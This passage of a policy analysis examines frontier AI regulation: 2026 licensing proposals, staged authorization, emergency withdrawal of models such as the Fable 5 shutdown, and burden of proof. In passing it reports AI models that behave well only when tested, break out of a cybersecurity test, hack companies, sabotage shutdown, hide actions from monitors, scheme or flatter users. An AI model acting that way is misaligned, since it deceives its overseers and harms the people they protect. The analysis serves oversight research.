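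*Certified Safe* identifies several unsolved problems. The most serious include secret internal use, writing a complete list of requirements, and proving that a model meets them. The computation threshold will also become less useful as training methods improve. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, but by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. Companies might also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI model that can recognize a test might similarly meet the requirements only while being tested, even if nobody at the company intended it.

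### Three proposals from 2026

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, about a week after OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, followed in August with *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. All three are addressed mainly to Congress.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, from developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | "The most capable" models, with no threshold given | Developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in a year |
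| Main test | Regular review by an independent evaluator | Government evaluation before public release | Continuous government examination against minimum standards |
| Who decides on release | Developer, unless an agency acts on a listed violation | Developer | Developer, unless the government intervenes |
| Consequence of failure | Fines, or a ban on deploying further models | Publication of the findings and the developer's response | Penalties, court action or an emergency order |

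Anthropic would let an agency act if a required report or evaluation is missing, or if the evaluator was not independent or qualified or lacked enough time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One suggested limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but it would also prevent them from acting on a risk that a qualified evaluator missed.

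Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's proposal, describes Anthropic's plan as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison overstates the plan's strictness, because the plan lets a developer release a model without approval, whereas an airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the agency certifies it. Anthropic adds in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version and strengthen it later.

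OpenAI's plan would make testing mandatory once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough staff and expertise. CAISI, which tested GPT-5.6, could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects the main shortage to be of experts, whom AI companies can pay more.

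Khan acknowledges a reasonable argument for OpenAI's approach, which is that it avoids giving one government office the power to censor a technology that people use to write and speak. But OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that federal testing should help prevent harm. If the evaluator can't stop a release, testing prevents harm only when the developer chooses to act on the results. OpenAI would add some pressure by barring federal agencies from using models that haven't had a recognized evaluation.

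ARI's plan also requires no license, but it is stricter when evidence is in doubt. If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until they resolve the dispute. Federal standards could become stricter but never lower the margin of safety. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model immediately, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which makes the whole system a kind of provisional approval.

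The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would prohibit the deployment of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer took part in a federal testing program. Developers that took part could deploy their models regardless of the test results.

### Does drug-style approval fit frontier AI?

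Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that required testing and the regulator's veto, the two halves of approval regulation, strengthen each other. Companies test more because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. They also behave better because they will need approval for their next product. This incentive to behave well should be strong for frontier developers, which release new models every few months.

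However, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug approval model would transfer easily to frontier AI. A drug regulator deals with an identifiable molecule and sponsor, and it usually knows where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have well-tested ways to measure liver damage. With frontier AI, the regulated product is hard to define because a model's abilities also depend on the tools and software around it. Several companies may share responsibility for one system. Some harms could spread to people who never used the system, and nobody can assign a meaningful probability to some other harms.

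The lack of probabilities is much harder to overcome than the other difficulties. A drug trial can be made large enough to detect a known side effect, but adding users to an AI trial will not reveal the odds of a disaster that nobody knows how to look for. Finding the companies is easy, since there are roughly five frontier developers in the United States by Khan's count. A regulator could also define the product as a model together with its tools and safeguards, and require a new review when those change.

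Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. Drug approval developed this way. The FDA's phased trials owe much to advances in cancer research, especially at the National Cancer Institute. This supports starting with reporting and testing duties. But Carpenter and Ezell also argue that the FDA's power to set testing rules depends heavily on its veto, so an agency that only collects reports may be slow to learn what evidence a decision requires. It might learn more if it had a narrow veto over one step, such as opening a model to the public.

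### A pathway in four stages

The parts of these proposals can be combined into a staged authorization for a hypothetical hosted model. The four-step sequence below is illustrative, as are its caps, criteria and expiry dates.

| Stage | Exposure cap | Exit criterion | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 500 employees, and no access to the developer's training systems | No attempt to get around controls in 10,000 monitored tasks | 3 months |
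| Vetted partners | 50 organizations with up to 100 users each | None of 3,000 attacks by outside testers defeats the public safeguards | 4 months |
| Capped public access | 1 million verified accounts | Developer catches at least 190 of 200 accounts that examiners secretly open to seek dangerous help | 6 months |
| General release | No limit on accounts, but the developer must keep hosting the model | Fresh tests for renewal | 12 months |

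The idea that the regulator decides at each gate comes from *Certified Safe*, which also suggests a separate category for models that only trusted employees use. The secret accounts extend its idea of tests that the developer can't prepare for. Treating internal use as deployment comes from ARI. The partner stage resembles what developers already do and what Executive Order 14409 encourages. The expiry dates draw on *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which recommends licenses that lapse unless renewed. It also discusses separate gates for offering access through an interface and for publishing weights. General release here covers only interface access, because later expiry dates would have no effect once the weights were published.

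If the developer met a criterion in two weeks, it could apply to move on without waiting for its permission to expire. If it had not met the criterion by the expiry date, access would drop back to the previous stage's cap. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when a government evaluator misses a deadline. Here the extension would keep the existing cap, so delay by either side would never widen access.

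Each exit criterion has limits. A clean record over 10,000 tasks gives 95% confidence that the true rate of evasion is below about 3 in 10,000. If employees ran 100,000 tasks a day, there could still be up to 30 attempts a day, so monitoring would have to continue. If 3,000 attacks fail, that suggests a success rate below 0.1%, but only for attacks like those the testers tried. The secret accounts provide the strongest evidence of the three. A developer whose true detection rate was 90% would have less than a 1% chance of catching 190 out of 200. This test is only realistic once the model is open to the public, which is a good reason for a capped public stage.

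### Does internal use count as deployment?

ARI defines deployment to include a developer's own use of a model. *Certified Safe* also requires a certificate for internal use, though with fewer requirements on matters such as bias. OpenAI's proposed government evaluation would instead apply before public release, but OpenAI also wants outside assessors to examine powerful internal systems periodically. Anthropic's public risk reports would cover internal models substantially riskier than those it sells. Its framework doesn't make clear whether the agency could block a model that only employees use.

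The case for reviewing internal use is strong, because an internal model can reach sensitive company systems and may do much of the work of building its successor. But a review that began only when staff started using the model would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. Authorization before training, as in *Certified Safe*, could have set containment rules for the tests as well.

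Developers can reasonably object that they have to run a model to produce evidence about it, so they could never complete an application if every experiment needed permission. A practical boundary would place isolated tests under the training authorization and start the internal stage when the model did real work or gained access to the company's systems.

Regulators would still have to detect internal use that a company did not report. ARI proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how much computing they devote to autonomous AI research and how much of the output people check. Inspectors could compare these figures with server records. This would help, but *Certified Safe* rates unauthorized internal deployment among the hardest problems because a company can gain a great deal from it and outsiders can see very little of it.

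### Reviewing an updated model

Developers change hosted models often, sometimes to fix a safety problem. Fully reviewing every change would delay those fixes, but without any review, the model in use could gradually become different from the one approved. *Certified Safe* would let a certified model stay in use during safety fixes, provided the developer notified the agency and repeated some tests after significant changes. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds to determine when a new version needs another evaluation but doesn't propose any.

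Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers of medical devices, including those that contain AI, seek FDA authorization for future changes by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The FDA's guidance asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software reads chest scans might retrain it on images from a new scanner if accuracy stays above an agreed level. A change in what the device is for would normally need a new review.

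A similar plan for a frontier model could allow updates that improve refusals, add languages or speed up responses, each with its own tests. New tools, a large amount of extra training or longer periods of unsupervised work would send the model back to an earlier stage.

The comparison is imperfect because changes to a general-purpose model can affect behavior unrelated to their purpose. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code sometimes made it malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. The required tests would therefore have to cover more than the changed feature, and they should compare each update with the version the regulator approved. If ten updates in a row each made a model 10% more likely to answer dangerous requests, the total increase would be about 160%, even though each step might look acceptable.

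### When no exit criterion is reliable

Khan points out that there is no accepted test for loss of human control or for AI that speeds up its own development, two of the main risks in OpenAI's plan. *Certified Safe* insists that every requirement be testable now or soon, but it also advises regulators to rely more on broad principles at first, while models are poorly understood. Under this approach, the developer would submit a safety case for the board to judge.

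A weak test can be worse than an openly uncertain judgment if officials treat a pass as proof of safety. Suppose 10% of models at this level are dangerous, and a test catches 70% of dangerous models but also fails 20% of safe ones. A model that passes still has a 4% chance of being dangerous. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the test would have to catch more than 99% of dangerous models.

If no test is good enough, the safest default is to keep the model at its current stage and limit what it can do, for example by blocking access to its own training systems. A cap on users would help less, since one copy might be enough to cause the harm. However, this default could hold back a safe and useful model for a long time while researchers look for a better test. The regulator could let the developer argue for wider access using other evidence, but it should say openly that it is making a judgment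 and grant the permission only for a short period.

### What US law allows

Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run such a system, according to Mark and Scher. Courts now expect clear authorization from Congress on questions of major economic or political importance. An earlier executive order used the Defense Production Act to require reports on AI training, but that act is meant to secure supplies for national defense and would be a weak basis for blocking releases.

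Ordinary rulemaking is also slow. White House review can take 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards. With a comment period of 30 to 60 days, a new rule could take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft it. Congress can exempt an agency from much of this process, which would let the agency update its tests as models change.

Free speech law could affect who carries the burden of proof. Courts have not settled whether AI models or their outputs count as protected speech. If models or outputs are protected, Mark and Scher expect courts could treat a license as an advance restriction on speech. The law would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify a refusal. That last requirement is hard to reconcile with affirmative safety. The requirement might not apply if courts saw the rules as controlling how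 developers release models, regardless of what the models express, but Mark and Scher think some safety tests could fall outside this description.

Due process usually entitles a company to a hearing before it loses a license, unless the danger is imminent. Mark and Scher favor licenses that expire, because a permanent license would create a permanent entitlement. But for expiry dates to work in a staged authorization, Congress would also have to override the rule that keeps an old license in force while a renewal is pending. That rule kept the Oyster Creek reactor's old license in force.

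## Withdrawing permission once an AI system is in use

Revoking a license or letting it expire protects people only if the system stops running. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to switch off two frontier models within hours, although it had never licensed them. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the order.

### Four separate questions

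A withdrawal can succeed only if someone is technically able to switch the system off, someone has the legal power to order it, and whoever holds that power is willing to use it. These three conditions together determine w, the chance that withdrawal succeeds. In the earlier worked example, provisional approval was better than refusal only if w was above about 0.43. If each condition independently has a 75% chance of holding, w is about 0.42, just below that threshold.

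Even a successful withdrawal may not undo the harm. Switching off a model stops it from writing new attack code, but anyone who already has such code keeps it.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
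| June 12 | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic disables both models for everyone that evening |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| June 26 | The department lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stays off |
| June 30 | The department lifts its controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

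The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

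Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs an export license, effective immediately and without public consultation. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license "until further notice" before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The FDA, by contrast, took 30 months to remove Makena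 after proposing its withdrawal.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. A future order might be more selective, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

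Export law probably did not give Lutnick this power. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a person who prompts Fable receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from every country.

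Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop a cyberweapon. That theory would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking all use of the model.

### The evidence and the settlement

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. It argued that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

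Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and at least eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the reported bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But they cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so the method might still have unlocked something more dangerous. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon," but the government published no evidence for this, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

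To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after Fable's return that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

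Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. Lutnick had determined that its safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners," according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. That order makes sense if the main worry was who might use the model. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time," as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. When he lifted the remaining controls, he explained publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not say what Anthropic had been required to show.

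### What customers lost

Anthropic's older models kept running, so many customers could switch to one of them, but switching took work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models, including those that automatically adopted Anthropic's latest release. Some companies would also have to check a substitute against their own validation procedures or industry regulations.

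The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company, which has staff in Canada, said it had a contractual right to Fable 5 and called the model "integral" to its platform. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but they show how quickly a business can build around a new model. Fable had been public for only three days, so the disruption was probably much smaller than it would have been after a year.

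Organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. If Mythos was better at this than other models, the shutdown delayed some repairs while also limiting some attackers.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic could stop Fable quickly because it controlled access to every copy, much as Cruise could take all its cars off the road. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies that people have downloaded.

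A developer may be unable to withdraw a model after releasing its weights. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, then took the weights down within about a day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the weights under a license that allowed sharing, and copies soon reappeared on Hugging Face.

Runway, an AI video company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024 without explaining why. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had found child sexual abuse images in a dataset used to train the model and had urged websites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. Users put a copy of the model on the same site, and nobody knows how many private copies exist.

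Asking people to delete a model they have downloaded would not be enough to withdraw it, even if nearly all of them complied. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% deleted it, 100 people would still have copies, and any one of them could upload it again.

Delisting can still reduce harm. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so most people use them through hosting companies, which a government could order to stop offering them. This would make casual misuse harder but would do much less against a criminal group that rented servers and ran the model privately.

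Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by shutting down a hosted model. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the Fable exploit. If that ability was dangerous, anyone with enough computing power could still get it after Fable went offline.

### Dependence as a brake

The longer people use a system, the more it costs them to lose it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability p that a system is unsafe. Leaving an unsafe system on would cause harm H, while removing the system would cost its users D, whether or not it was unsafe. Removal is worthwhile if

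p > D/H.

If H is 100 and D is 5, the regulator should act once it is more than 5% sure of the danger. If dependence raises D to 40, it should wait until it is more than 40% sure. A regulator may reasonably tolerate more risk from a system that hospitals rely on than from a novelty, but it will then leave more unsafe systems in use.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows that users can depend on an AI system emotionally as well as practically. When the company launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users objected. Some had built the model into their work, and others described it as a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

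OpenAI tried again on January 29, 2026, announcing that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With roughly 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that could mean several hundred thousand people. Users protested and signed petitions, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It had given two weeks' notice and improved the replacements, and most users had already switched to other models.

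These were a company's decisions about its own product, so they are only indirect evidence of how a regulator would behave. They suggest that users' attachment to a system can protect it from withdrawal even when it has serious faults. Families suing OpenAI alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged suicidal users, and the warmth that made people want to keep the model may also have made it more dangerous for some of them. Users who lose a model can complain immediately, while people protected by its withdrawal may never know that they were.

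There is much less evidence about critical users, such as hospitals and power companies. The June shutdown offers a little, because Lutnick let selected organizations have Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5, and Axios reported that allies' cyber capabilities had suffered in the meantime. But the loss of a model that had been available for three days doesn't show what would happen if a hospital lost one it used to set drug doses.

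### The European power to remove models

The European Commission has been able to enforce its power to remove general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can "request" that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

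Lawmakers loosely defined when the Commission can use its strongest measure. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU. But for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, Article 93 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate." This lets the Commission act on dangers that lawmakers did not foresee, but a developer cannot tell in advance what would get its model removed.

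The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the Commission describes technical discussions as its "first tool of choice" and its formal powers as a fallback.

The Commission has not yet announced using Article 93 to remove a model. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11 a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement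 test over lab incidents*). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Article 93 is poorly suited to these incidents. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research. Even if they are wrong, taking a model off the European market would not stop its developer from testing it in California.

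### Two American bills

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026 would create specific powers to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists Obernolte's bill as pending in committee.

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering, suspend particular users, or shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after a serious incident, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing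 at least 10 people.

The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the incident that included the Hugging Face breach, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It might not cover a similar incident, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's model had been taking a cybersecurity test. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the model broke out of the test, but Congress could settle the question by writing that into the bill.

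The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model before any harm occurs, including a model that only its developer uses, if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. For cyberattacks and weapons, the model's help would have to be "not otherwise publicly available." If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon report alone could not have met that standard.

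The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. A final order would require written findings, and every order would have to state what would end it. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

| | June 2026 letter | Article 93 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
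|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None stated | "Necessary and appropriate" | Imminent catastrophic risk | Serious incident that has already occurred |
| Warning to developer | 90 minutes to comply | Optional dialogue | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | None required |
| Time limit | None | None stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None stated |
| Fallback for users | None | None stated | None required, but an order can be partial | Regulators must consider requiring one |

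The FRONTIER Act would be the only legal way for the government to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is meant to prevent another improvised order, but officials might avoid it by giving a different reason, such as military espionage.

Neither bill solves the problem of open weights. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. An order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified versions of a model but bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Someone who had independently downloaded the weights could probably keep using them.

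### What would make withdrawal credible

The trigger for withdrawing permission should be specific enough for a developer to prepare for it. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have begun drafting a scale for bypasses like the one Amazon's researchers found. Scores would depend on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A regulator could announce in advance that a high score would bring a restriction within a day, and that the restriction would end once outside testers could no longer reproduce the bypass. Companies shouldn't set the threshold alone, because they lose money when a model goes offline. A regulator would also need some discretion to act on dangers the scale doesn't cover.

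Fallback systems make it less harmful to act on weak evidence. In the example above, a substitute that met three quarters of users' needs would reduce D from 40 to 10, so the regulator should act once it was more than 10% sure, rather than 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. This was easy because the previous version was ready. Developers could keep an older version available, and hospitals and utilities could practice switching to it. But Anthropic's tests of its own weaker models suggest that an older version may share the flaw, so critical users also need a way to work without AI.

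If a problem develops slowly, two weeks' notice would let customers test a replacement. When an emergency leaves no time for notice, the regulator could first block the dangerous ability or suspend suspicious accounts, and shut down the whole model only if that failed. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider such steps and require a company under an order to tell users how the order might affect them.

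Courts should be able to review an order while it is still in force. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the government may need to restrict a model temporarily, but calls for disclosure and judicial review to prevent officials from punishing companies they dislike. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer a hearing at the Commerce Department within 30 days of applying, with the burden of proof on the Secretary. However, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended within the 45-day provisional period without a judge examining the evidence. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge an order in a federal appeals court immediately, but the order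 would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise.

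## Whether the burden of proof stays with the developer

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would carry the burden of proof at a hearing on a suspended model. Affirmative safety puts that burden on the developer. An early permission can combine the two by requiring the developer to show that a system is safe before it enters use, and the government to show that it is dangerous before withdrawing it.

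### What the principle demands

Under Wasil and colleagues' approach, the regulator denies permission to a developer that can't show its risks are below the regulator's limits, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the system. Their illustrative limit for AI escaping human control is 1 in 100,000. They contrast their approach with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. But they strongly agree with its principle that when there are catastrophic risks, development and deployment should stop until developers can manage them. They also want developers to have emergency plans, which could include a way to cut off access to a dangerous model, so the developer's duty continues after release.

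Putting the burden of proof on the developer achieves much less if the developer also judges the proof. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under companies' own safety frameworks, the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 10% on proof that its deployment safeguards were sufficient. The developer had acknowledged that it needed this proof before deployment, but it supplied none and did not mention outside verification.

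Some developers add safeguards when they lack proof that a model is safe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had not shown that the model crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic still added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that further tests would show this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI took a similar precaution with two of its systems. These precautions only partly meet the standard of affirmative safety, because each company still decided for itself that the added safeguards were enough.

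### Does a smaller permission need a smaller proof?

Defenders of provisional approval can point out that a limit on risk applies to an activity, and a trial with 1,000 users is a smaller activity than a worldwide launch. If harm is proportional to use, capping use at a hundredth of the full launch lets the developer meet the same limit with a failure rate a hundred times higher. The regulator can then accept weaker evidence for the trial without relaxing the limit. Some evidence also comes only from use, so a regulator who demanded it in advance would in effect prohibit the product. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, similarly argues that tests before release can no longer be the main means of control. It would give more weight to staged deployment, live usage data, incident handling and repeated authorization.

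This argument works only if the developer makes a new case each time the permission grows. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case in which Google DeepMind claimed that scheming, meaning an AI secretly pursuing its own goals, could not cause severe harm in any use inside Google. The claim depended on Google's oversight. Customers who buy the model don't get that oversight, so they have to build their own controls and show that those controls work.

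Critics worry more about how the permission ends. Doubt about a system's safety keeps it out of use before release but in use afterwards, because a regulator that removes it has to give reasons, survive a challenge and disappoint users. Suppose a regulator admits a system only if it puts the chance of serious danger below 1%, but can remove one only by showing that danger is more likely than not. A system estimated at 0.5% gets in, and it stays in use even if new evidence raises the estimate to 20%, which would fail the entry test. Provisional approval makes such cases more common because it admits the systems that regulators know least about, whose risk estimates are likely to change the most.

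Whether a pathway keeps the burden of proof on the developer depends on its terms. The critics are right about permissions that continue until a regulator acts, but their objection is much weaker when a permission lapses, or stays at its cap, unless the developer submits more evidence.

### Five tests

Five questions bring out the terms that matter most:

- **Entry:** What must the developer show before anyone is exposed?
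- **Silence:** If nobody acts by the deadline, does the permission end, stay the same or grow?
- **Cap:** Does the limit on exposure also limit the worst possible harm?
- **Detection:** Could the hazard that matters show up at this stage?
- **Consent:** Who bears the harm in the meantime, and did they agree to it?

| Pathway | Entry | Silence | Cap | Detection | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
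| US accelerated drug approval | Safety, and an effect on a surrogate | Approval continues | None on patient numbers | Good, if the trial finishes | Patients choose the drug |
| Low-power reactor license | Safety at low power | Power stays capped | Limits most of the worst harm | Core faults, but not earthquake flaws | Neighbors have no choice |
| Drone waiver | Safety equal to the ordinary rule | No waiver | Partial | Poor while an observer helps | People below have no choice |
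| California driverless permits | Mostly the company's own certification | Company stays at its stage | Partial, since one car can kill | Common faults only | Riders agree, pedestrians don't |
| UK financial sandbox | Readiness and customer safeguards | Firm stays restricted | Limits most losses | Early faults, but not slow losses | Customers choose the product |
| EU test outside a sandbox | A written plan | Plan takes effect in some countries | Partial | Often too small | Subjects agree, bystanders don't |
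| Utah prescription pilot | An accepted plan, then doctors' reviews | Company stays at its stage | Partial, through the drug list | Disputed renewals, but not later harm | Patients choose the service |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Tests, with no published standard | Release was the default | Doubtful | Problems for ordinary users, but not attacks | The public has no choice |

The low-power license comes closest to affirmative safety. The owner has to prove its case, delay doesn't raise the power limit, and the limit removes most of the danger. People living nearby can't refuse the risk, but they can contest the owner's evidence.

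The answers on entry and silence determine who carries the burden, and those on cap and detection determine whether the regulator can justify accepting a lighter proof. If a cap doesn't limit the worst harm, the developer should have to give a full showing on that harm before the first stage, because the people at risk are no safer during that stage than they would be later. Although a patient can accept a risk to their own health, a company trying a frontier model can't accept the risk of a cyberattack on everyone else's behalf, so its consent can't make up for a missing cap.

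A reviewer's failure to respond by a deadline is likely to matter more for AI than it has for drugs or reactors. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Reviewers may therefore miss deadlines often.

### How many clean trials a rare failure takes

Detection is the hardest of the five tests for frontier models to pass, partly because of the same arithmetic that calls for about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. In general terms, suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

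(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

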